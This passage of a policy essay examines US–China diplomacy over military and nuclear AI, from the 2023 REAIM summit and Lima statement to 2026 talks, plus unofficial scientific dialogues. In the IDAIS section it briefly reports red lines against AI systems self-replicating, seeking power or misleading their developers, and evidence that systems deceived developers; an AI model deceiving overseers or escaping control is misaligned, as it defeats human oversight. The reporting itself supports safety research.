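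China endorsed the call to action but not the American declaration, and recommended that countries work through the United Nations. The call to action came from two middle-sized host countries, and China endorsed it on the same terms as everyone else. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) traces one of the declaration's measures to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and notes how closely it resembles NATO's. Steene worked on the declaration at the Pentagon. Chinese generals would have had good reason to dislike rules that came from the armed forces they were preparing to fight. Endorsing the declaration would also have committed China to publishing information about how it carried out the measures.

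Chinese diplomats could also say that Washington was offering voluntary practices in place of law. Most states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons wanted a binding agreement, and the United States opposed one. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". In 2018 China had said in those talks that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition required such weapons to meet several conditions, including that nobody could switch them off once launched, so the ban would have covered almost nothing that either country was planning to build.

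### The text without the nuclear clause

No other government had publicly endorsed the American declaration by the end of October 2023. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised version. There were 54 when the endorsing states first met in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). More than half were European, and China was still not among them.

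The revised text has ten practices instead of twelve. It moves the promise of further discussions to a separate list of commitments and drops the nuclear clause. In a smaller change that has attracted less notice, the November text also omits the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", which February's practice on taking care with AI weapons had included. But it does call on armed forces to train people against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it, and to consider how AI could help protect civilians.

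*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the United States to seek agreement on the nuclear norms that it had removed. Steene and Jenks do not explain the removal. The United States most likely wanted more signatures. Most of the endorsing states have no nuclear weapons, and some, such as Austria, want to ban them, so they would have been reluctant to sign a text on how best to manage their use. The clause mattered most for nuclear-armed countries, and American officials were already raising it with Beijing directly.

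### Replicator, and a pledge that did not come

Between the two versions of the declaration, the Pentagon announced a programme that made any promise about drones much harder. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said that Replicator would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months. She said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Commanders can accept losing cheap drones more readily than American warships and aircraft, which are expensive and slow to replace.

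Such a fleet depends on software. A few operators cannot steer thousands of drones one by one, and an enemy can cut a drone off from its operator by jamming the radio link. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to let the drone find its target and finish the attack without further human approval. Pentagon policy allows this if senior officials have reviewed the weapon and people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Replicator was consistent with the declaration, but a Chinese official could fairly read "responsible use" as permitting the careful use of AI weapons against China. China had similar plans. The PLA's doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, and Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones. By August 2025, according to press reports, the Pentagon had received hundreds of Replicator systems rather than thousands.

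In the days before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were ready to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. The Organization for World Peace's *US Leads Groundbreaking Global Collaboration on Military AI Guidelines* also mentioned the possibility of such a pledge. At Woodside, the presidents agreed only to hold talks on AI.

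The nuclear half of the reported pledge was easier to agree on than the ban on AI in drones. The drone ban would have required Biden to give up a programme that the Pentagon had announced eleven weeks earlier and Xi to restrain an industry in which China led, and nobody could have verified compliance. As far as anyone knows, neither government planned to let AI launch nuclear missiles, so the nuclear half required no such sacrifice, but agreement on it still took another year.

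### From Woodside to Lima

Sullivan attributes the delay to Chinese officials' inherent scepticism of American proposals to reduce risk and to Russia's opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies. Agreeing to such language with Washington would have shown that Beijing differed from Moscow on nuclear matters. He adds that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", especially on security.

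Sullivan was the chief American negotiator, and his explanation favors his own government. Another reason is how Chinese officials see arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that they believe arms talks helped weaken the Soviet Union, and that China never had a Cuban missile crisis to persuade its leaders otherwise. Even a harmless sentence about nuclear weapons could look to them like the start of a process in which Washington would ask for more. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more to fear from such a process.

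The second REAIM summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, seemed to confirm that Beijing would not change its position. Nearly 100 countries took part, and about 60, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, endorsed a "blueprint for action". According to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, its themes were human control, risk assessment and safeguards against using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. The blueprint also restored, almost word for word, the nuclear clause that the Americans had dropped from their declaration. China and roughly 30 other countries did not sign. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* noted that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to make such a commitment.

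On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima on the sidelines of the APEC summit. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that the Chinese government's summary included the same point. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before.

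The wording was narrower than in Seoul. Xi accepted human control over the decision itself, but the words "informing and executing" were gone. He may have objected to those words, or he may have preferred to make the promise to an American president rather than sign a text that other governments had drafted. Besides the nuclear sentence the Americans wanted, the two sides added one for the Chinese about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase very close to one in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

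The timing is also evidence that tension in one area does not always block agreement in another. Four months before the Lima statement, Beijing had suspended the arms control consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It treated the statement as separate from those consultations, even though the subject was nuclear weapons.

### What the Lima statement leaves out

A leader who decides whether to use nuclear weapons depends on a chain of work by other people and machines. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch, and software sorts real missiles from false alarms. Officers judge whether the warning is credible, and planners prepare a list of targets and possible responses. The leader chooses, and crews carry out the order. The Lima statement covers the leader's choice but not the use of AI in the rest of the chain.

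An error early in that chain can matter more than who makes the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm. The system had misread sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had reason to doubt the report because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. A duty officer would find it harder to overrule an AI system that combined many sources and presented its conclusion as 97 per cent certain. If that conclusion were wrong, a president with perhaps ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but would base it on false information.

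Software that ranks targets and predicts the enemy's reply can similarly narrow a leader's choices, for example from ten options to three. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a launch-on-warning posture, in which it could fire its missiles before an enemy's arrive. If that is right, China would be most tempted to use AI in early warning, and the United States should most want a promise about its use there.

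The US position is broader than the Lima statement. In May 2026 the Trump administration reported to the conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing and for executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control states that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons must stay under human control. The Chinese position covers more than nuclear weapons but does not mention how decisions are informed.

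The phrase "in the loop" is less precise than it sounds. The Pentagon defined it in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target, whereas a person "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, notes that the phrase generally conveys a degree of direct human involvement. It doesn't specify how much, so an officer with thirty seconds to approve a recommendation would count as in the loop. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions of how AI might be used in nuclear operations, and no active talks on putting the principle of keeping a human in the loop into practice.

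### The Shenzhen understanding

Support for wider rules on military AI had fallen by then. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. The 35 included Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, though both had signed in The Hague three years earlier.

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for advanced AI). He added in the same sentence that SI "should not be allowed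 to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different promises. Requiring a person to be involved in any military decision that AI makes would bar a drone from choosing its own target. A ban on autonomy in "major" actions would still allow it in small ones. The last version covers only the launch of an operation, so an admiral could order thousands of drones into the Taiwan Strait and then let them select their own targets. Bessent leads the administration's AI talks with China but has no authority over the armed forces, and he was speaking on television, so he may not have chosen his words carefully.

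China's account contains none of them. The nearest thing in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is Xi's call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two presidents. It does not mention military decisions, so Xi could have meant chatbots and power grids as much as missiles. An American official has described a Chinese promise that Beijing has not put in writing, the reverse of what happened after Bali in 2022, when Beijing published American assurances that Washington had not recorded.

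Neither government has published a text. Udinmwen (2026), in the TechRadar report *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The largest gap is the meaning of "major". Sinking a warship would surely count, but the two sides may disagree about jamming a satellite, seizing an underwater drone or shutting down a port's computers. They may also disagree about defensive weapons, since ships' anti-missile guns already fire automatically once a crew has switched them on. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and could publish a text there.

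| Text | What people must control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | People stay responsible for military decisions that use AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | All that is critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Wrote it | Did not join |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | Wrote it | Did not join |
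| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Same nuclear clause as in February 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | People stay responsible for weapons that use AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | "Major" military operations, according to Bessent | Announced it | Has not confirmed the military part |

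### Why such promises pass

The promises both countries accepted required them to give up little. In Lima, Sullivan told reporters that the statement was not prompted by any concern that either side was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called it "a good place to start".

The game of restraint and racing described earlier shows why a promise like this needs so little trust. Suppose "racing" now means letting AI decide on nuclear launches. Each side gets 4 if neither does so and 0.5 if both do. A government that does it alone gets only 1, because it risks an accidental war and gains almost nothing, while the government that holds back gets 2. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, and automating is worth *p*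 + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 0.5*p*. Restraint is better for any *p*, so each government would keep the promise even if it expected the other to break it.

A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might gain from a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow, it passed the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own version with AI. China has more cause for this fear than the United States because its arsenal is smaller, which might help explain why Beijing hesitated over the Lima statement, which rules out such systems.

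Limits on autonomous drones are much harder to agree on. A side that insists on human approval for each strike will lose drones to jamming while its enemy's keep attacking, so a government would want to be sure the other was holding back before it did the same. AI for early warning falls somewhere in between, because a government that refuses it may respond more slowly but is also less likely to start a war by mistake. This pattern fits what the two governments have signed. It also suggests that the next promise will be harder to reach than the last, even if relations improve.

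Presidents can also make such promises without a vote in Congress. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". His government had tightened its chip controls four days earlier, which supports his claim.

### What they are worth without verification

Neither country can check whether the other keeps promises made in Lima or Shenzhen, because software is hard to inspect. The programs that warn of an attack or recommend a response are also among the most secret things a state owns.

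In the United States, domestic rules partly make up for the lack of inspectors. Congress stated in its defence legislation for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. DiNapoli cites a White House rule that forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human from such decisions. A later president could change the rule, and Congress's provision is a statement of policy, but officials who ignored either would risk exposure by journalists, inspectors general or the opposition. China has published its principle in a white paper, but no outside body could tell whether the PLA was following it, so Americans have to take more on trust than the Chinese do.

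American safeguards are also weaker for conventional weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, at a time when the Pentagon's leadership wants to adopt AI at "wartime speed". Such a law would make clear what the Shenzhen understanding means, at least on the American side.

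Some American critics would rather sign nothing. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, warns that talks can drift into binding limits that favour a side that breaks them over one that honours them. This is a strong objection to a treaty on drones, where a country could gain by cheating, but a weak one to the Lima statement, because the United States would want to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons whatever China did. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also avoid a deal modelled on arms control, but they want the two countries to exchange technical practices on matters such as weapons-related misuse and reliability failures.

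Above all, the Lima statement lacked that exchange. In March 2023 the American consultant Anja Manuel welcomed the State Department's norms as a limited start. In *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* (Manuel 2023), she argued that even talks without an agreement would help, because experts would get to know each other and learn which of their assumptions were dangerous. *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (VOV World 2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks would follow Lima, and the Arms Control Association found none under way twenty months later. The statement may still have helped officers in both countries who wanted to resist automation, because they could quote their own president, but it gave them nothing to discuss with each other.

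Beijing could improve on the Lima statement by accepting the word "informing", which Washington still uses for its own forces. Officials could then explain to each other, without showing any software, how their duty officers would check an AI-generated missile warning and how many independent sources they would need before waking a president. Each side would reveal a little about how quickly it could respond to an attack, but it would gain some reason to believe that an officer in the other capital would question a false alarm, as Petrov did.

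## Unofficial talks and scientific cooperation

American and Chinese experts were already holding the kind of exchange that the Lima statement lacked, through unofficial (track 2) talks. Some of these talks were years old by 2023, and others began that year, when the two governments were barely in contact. Ordinary scientific cooperation fared worse because it depends on visas, data and an agreement between the governments.

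### Contacts in 2023

In July 2023 Kissinger, then 100, went to Beijing as a private citizen. He met Li Shangfu, the defence minister who had refused talks with Austin six weeks earlier, and Xi received him in the guesthouse where Kissinger had negotiated with Zhou Enlai in 1971. Kerry, in Beijing on official business that week, did not see Xi. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said it was unfortunate that a private citizen could meet the defence minister when the American government could not. Receiving Kissinger let Chinese leaders show that they wanted better relations without dropping their demand that Washington lift its sanctions on Li. Kissinger also raised AI with them, three months before he and Allison published their article.

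That month and again in October, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarises that report, says the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions, and that American, British and Chinese officials knew of the meetings beforehand. One source said international safety standards would be impossible without an agreement between these groups. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, acted as the go-between and that Chinese AI companies did not attend. The Chinese participants could therefore advise Beijing but could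 not change how Baidu or Alibaba tested a model.

The Brookings Institution and a security studies centre at Tsinghua began talks on military AI in 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two groups and in 2020 published companion essays urging both countries to put some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and to keep people in control of the weapons. In 2023 the project's experts worked on a shared glossary because the two sides often used the same term for different things. The two groups had discussed human control of AI weapons for several years before Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, though this does not show that the presidents' advisers took the idea from them.

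### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial talks began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the meeting, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The participants wanted to prevent the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

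Scientists in the unofficial dialogues asked AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define "red lines" and be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed one. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes both proposals alongside similar fears voiced separately in each country. But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such fears are. The dialogues have a similar limitation, because scientists who sign such statements were probably worried before they arrived.

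The second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by 24 experts, sets out five red lines. Under the first four, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four, because that would make tests for them unreliable.

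To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to prove that their models were safe. A country would have access to world markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Aviation is a rough precedent, because the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose safety oversight it considers inadequate. But AI models can be downloaded across borders, which is much harder to stop than a flight.

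In Venice that September, the scientists spent three days working out how to keep developers from breaching the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for agreements on preparing for emergencies, a system for developers to demonstrate that their models are safe, and independent research on how to verify such claims.

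In July 2025, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Shanghai and called on governments and researchers to ensure that advanced AI systems stay under human control and follow human values. They cited evidence that existing systems had deceived their developers, according to Gu's (2025) *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*. The *Special Edition* of the AI Safety in China newsletter adds that they again asked for red lines and wanted research on systems that are safe by design.

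At the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the scientists warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They expected biological misuse to follow soon after. Their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening safeguards on frontier models.

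### Whether governments listened

Chinese officials paid attention to these talks from early on. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the signatories included Fu Ying and some British government officials. TMTPost reported that in 2025 Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, met conference guests including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Shanghai statement.

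It is harder to show that the scientists changed policy. Weeks before the Beijing meeting, a Chinese standards committee told AI providers to be cautious about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. These warnings overlap with the red lines, perhaps because Chinese scientists influenced both texts or because both groups had read the same research. Two months after the meeting, governments and companies in Seoul adopted the idea of thresholds for intolerable risk, but China did not sign the ministers' statement. No government has adopted the proposal that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

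Xi made his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The specialists in the *Forum* doubted that he meant the same thing by it as scientists do. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects other encouraging remarks by Chinese leaders, but the institute campaigns for a treaty and so has an interest in finding them.

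In October 2025, former officials, scholars and industry experts from both countries met in Beijing to discuss the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes unofficial talks as often "the only functioning venue" for serious discussion of such issues. The participants asked the two governments to open talks on AI safety and to set up a high-level dialogue, involving leading AI companies, on systems that escape control. They also noted that the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so "AI safety" in one delegation's papers can cover much more than the other delegation expects.

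Seven months later the governments agreed to resume official talks, but alarm about Mythos is a more likely cause than the scientists' request. The unofficial talks probably helped more with preparation, since officials could draw on experts who already knew each other. Such contacts have continued alongside the official talks. A separate series that includes serving officials (track 1.5) held its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

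### What tension did to research

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, and the two governments usually renewed it every five years. It let government agencies work together on subjects such as influenza, weather and agriculture. In one joint project, researchers gave folic acid to women in China and showed that it prevents serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

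The agreement was due to expire on 27 August 2023. That June, Mike Gallagher and other House Republicans urged Blinken to let it lapse. They pointed out that an American agency had worked with China's weather service in 2018 to launch research balloons, and linked that project to the balloon over Montana. The State Department extended the agreement twice, for six months each time. It lapsed in August 2024 while the two sides were still negotiating.

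The United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement for five years on 13 December 2024, but narrowed its scope. According to the State Department, it covers only basic research between government agencies, adds protections for researchers and data, and excludes critical and emerging technologies. Washington counts AI among those technologies. American negotiators kept cooperation on earthquakes and disease by giving up the subjects that made the agreement hard to defend in Congress. The agreement does not stop universities from working together on AI, but their researchers can no longer cite it as a sign that both governments approve.

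*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write many papers together, more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it remained so through 2022. The size of the two countries explains part of this, since countries that produce the most papers also tend to produce the most joint ones. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. The data stop before 2023, so they cannot show how that year's tensions affected joint research.

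Growth in joint US–China AI research had slowed by 2021. Stanford University's AI Index counted about four times as many joint papers that year as in 2010, but the number rose by only 2.1 per cent from 2020, the smallest annual increase of the period. The pandemic had closed China's borders, so politics was not the only cause.

Visa rules made it harder for researchers to meet, including at conferences, where joint projects often start. A 2020 proclamation by Trump, which Biden kept, has kept many Chinese graduate students and researchers out of the United States because of their ties to institutions that Washington links to China's military. The October 2025 consensus called for Washington to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors.

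Chinese laws passed in 2021 require security reviews before some kinds of data leave the country, and in April 2023 China's largest academic database cut off foreign subscribers from part of its collection. Beijing relaxed the rules for academic cooperation in March 2024, except for personal information and "important data", a category that officials can interpret broadly. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred researchers in China from its restricted databases, which hold genetic and other sensitive health data.

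### Four risks and four areas of research

Even when scientists can meet, they may accidentally help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working together on AI safety. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It could also reveal secrets about something else, such as weaknesses in a power grid. Finally, it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software.

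They rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area of research | More capable AI everywhere | More help to the rival | Other secrets revealed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
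| Testing methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for reporting one. They carry little risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know, although governments sometimes use technical standards to favour their own companies. Infrastructure includes shared computers, which a rival could use to build something dangerous. Testing is sensitive because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A rival that learned such a technique from a joint safety test could use it to make its own models more useful.

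Verification research looks for ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Checking such a claim does not make the model better. A dishonest partner might build a backdoor into the verification tools to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors could also learn about a data centre's security while counting its chips. Some Chinese scholars also want to work on verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua website, Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere design independent checks that reveal neither trade secrets nor a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

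The ratings are expert judgements, and two of the 22 researchers, including Siddiqui, work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues. The paper also leaves out the benefits of cooperation in each area, which matters because the safest area to share may not be the most useful. Common definitions would not reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Joint tests might, but they carry a higher risk of leaking secrets.

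### Better brakes and faster driving

RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, was more worried about helping China. Its January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* warned that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more likely to follow its developers' values, but those could be the Communist Party's as easily as American ones. Research into how models work internally has also inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

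RAND's other concern was that armed forces would use AI more if it were more reliable. Days before RAND published its commentary, Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had also connected safety with speed, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. RAND accepted that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques, but thought that delaying them by even a few months could matter. It preferred talks on risk management and incident reporting, where Washington could learn from China's experience because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of reporting.

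Sheehan (2026) addressed the same worry that July in a Carnegie paper, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, without mentioning RAND. He proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two share warnings and good practice. He argued that Americans should want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He also thought that future advances in safety might come from China, and that officials who learned nothing about each other's precautions would assume the worst. He would end the talks if Beijing wanted only to trade cooperation on safety for chips.

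Sheehan's figures address RAND's concern about capability but not its concern about use. Suppose a technique cuts the risk of an accident per use of a military system by a quarter. If the army then uses the system a third more often, the number of accidents stays the same (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). If it uses the system twice as often, accidents rise by half. RAND's warning is therefore strongest for techniques that make military AI more dependable. It is much weaker for safeguards that stop criminals from stealing a model or using it to attack a hospital, because these give armies little reason to use AI more. Nobody can yet measure safety precisely enough to apply Sheehan's rule, but the two countries could start with these safeguards.

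RAND and Bucknall et al. both cite the American decision to share basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when the two countries came close to war over Cuba. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from detonating a warhead without the right code. The United States shared the designs because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the warheads worked. Many AI safety techniques are harder to separate from the underlying technology because they change the model itself.

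Washington did not extend the same help to Pakistan or China. American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, and RAND raises the same objection about AI. RAND also blames the lack of earlier contact between experts, since such contact had made cooperation with Moscow easier. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did begin exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. AI experts have had more contact than the nuclear scientists did, but the renewed Science and Technology Agreement does not cover their work, which depends largely on private organisers and on whether participants can get visas.

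## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed by Trump and Xi

Official talks on AI lapsed after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them, and in September they also agreed to set up the incident channel. The rivalry between the two countries had not eased. They had fought a trade war in 2025, and after the May summit *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, described their strategic competition as unchanged.

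### The trade war of 2025 and the truce

Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in stages from February 2025, and China retaliated. By mid-April the new American tariffs had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent, high enough to halt much of the trade between the two countries. That month China also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. Car makers soon ran short, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

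In a white paper published on 9 April, China's State Council Information Office (2025) claimed that China had "scrupulously honored" the 2020 phase one trade agreement and that the United States had not met its obligations. Bown's finding that China's purchases fell short contradicts the first claim. Each government therefore entered the next negotiation accusing the other of breaking the last deal.

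In May 2025 Washington and Beijing cut their new tariffs to 30 and 10 per cent respectively, but the truce nearly collapsed that autumn. On 29 September Washington extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Ten days later Beijing announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Washington had long claimed a similar power over foreign chips. Trump threatened a further tariff of 100 per cent. Officials worked out a settlement in Kuala Lumpur. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and suspended the newest measures for about a year.

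Each side had learned that it could badly damage the other's industry but could not stop the other from damaging its own. "We're always going to be rivals," Bessent said that November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025), but he thought the two countries could do some things together.

According to the Chinese account, Xi said at Busan that AI was among the areas where cooperation looked promising. The truce alone did not revive AI talks, and none followed for more than six months.

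### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Alarm about AI's threat to computer networks grew in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them, which had previously required skilled specialists. Banks, hospitals and power companies in both countries depend on much of the same software, so a criminal with such a model could threaten either country.

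Bessent told CNBC in May that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed vulnerable software, and would then do the same with smaller banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected similar leaps in ability from Google and OpenAI. Lee reported that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype but came to worry about their own networks.

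Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries should work together to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent gave a more specific aim for the talks, which was to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He also counted "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. The Chinese and American accounts had differed in much the same way after the Woodside summit.

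Chinese specialists supported the talks but attached conditions, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the AI Safety in China newsletter. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects, including ways to communicate about incidents, because one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two countries to build on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons with more detailed rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would share test methods and incident reports if the United States did too, but would not be "folded passively" into American procedures.

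Bessent seemed to want something less reciprocal. He told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". He also doubted that there would be any AI talks with China if China were leading. These remarks were probably meant for Americans who feared he would give too much away, but Chinese officials could also hear them.

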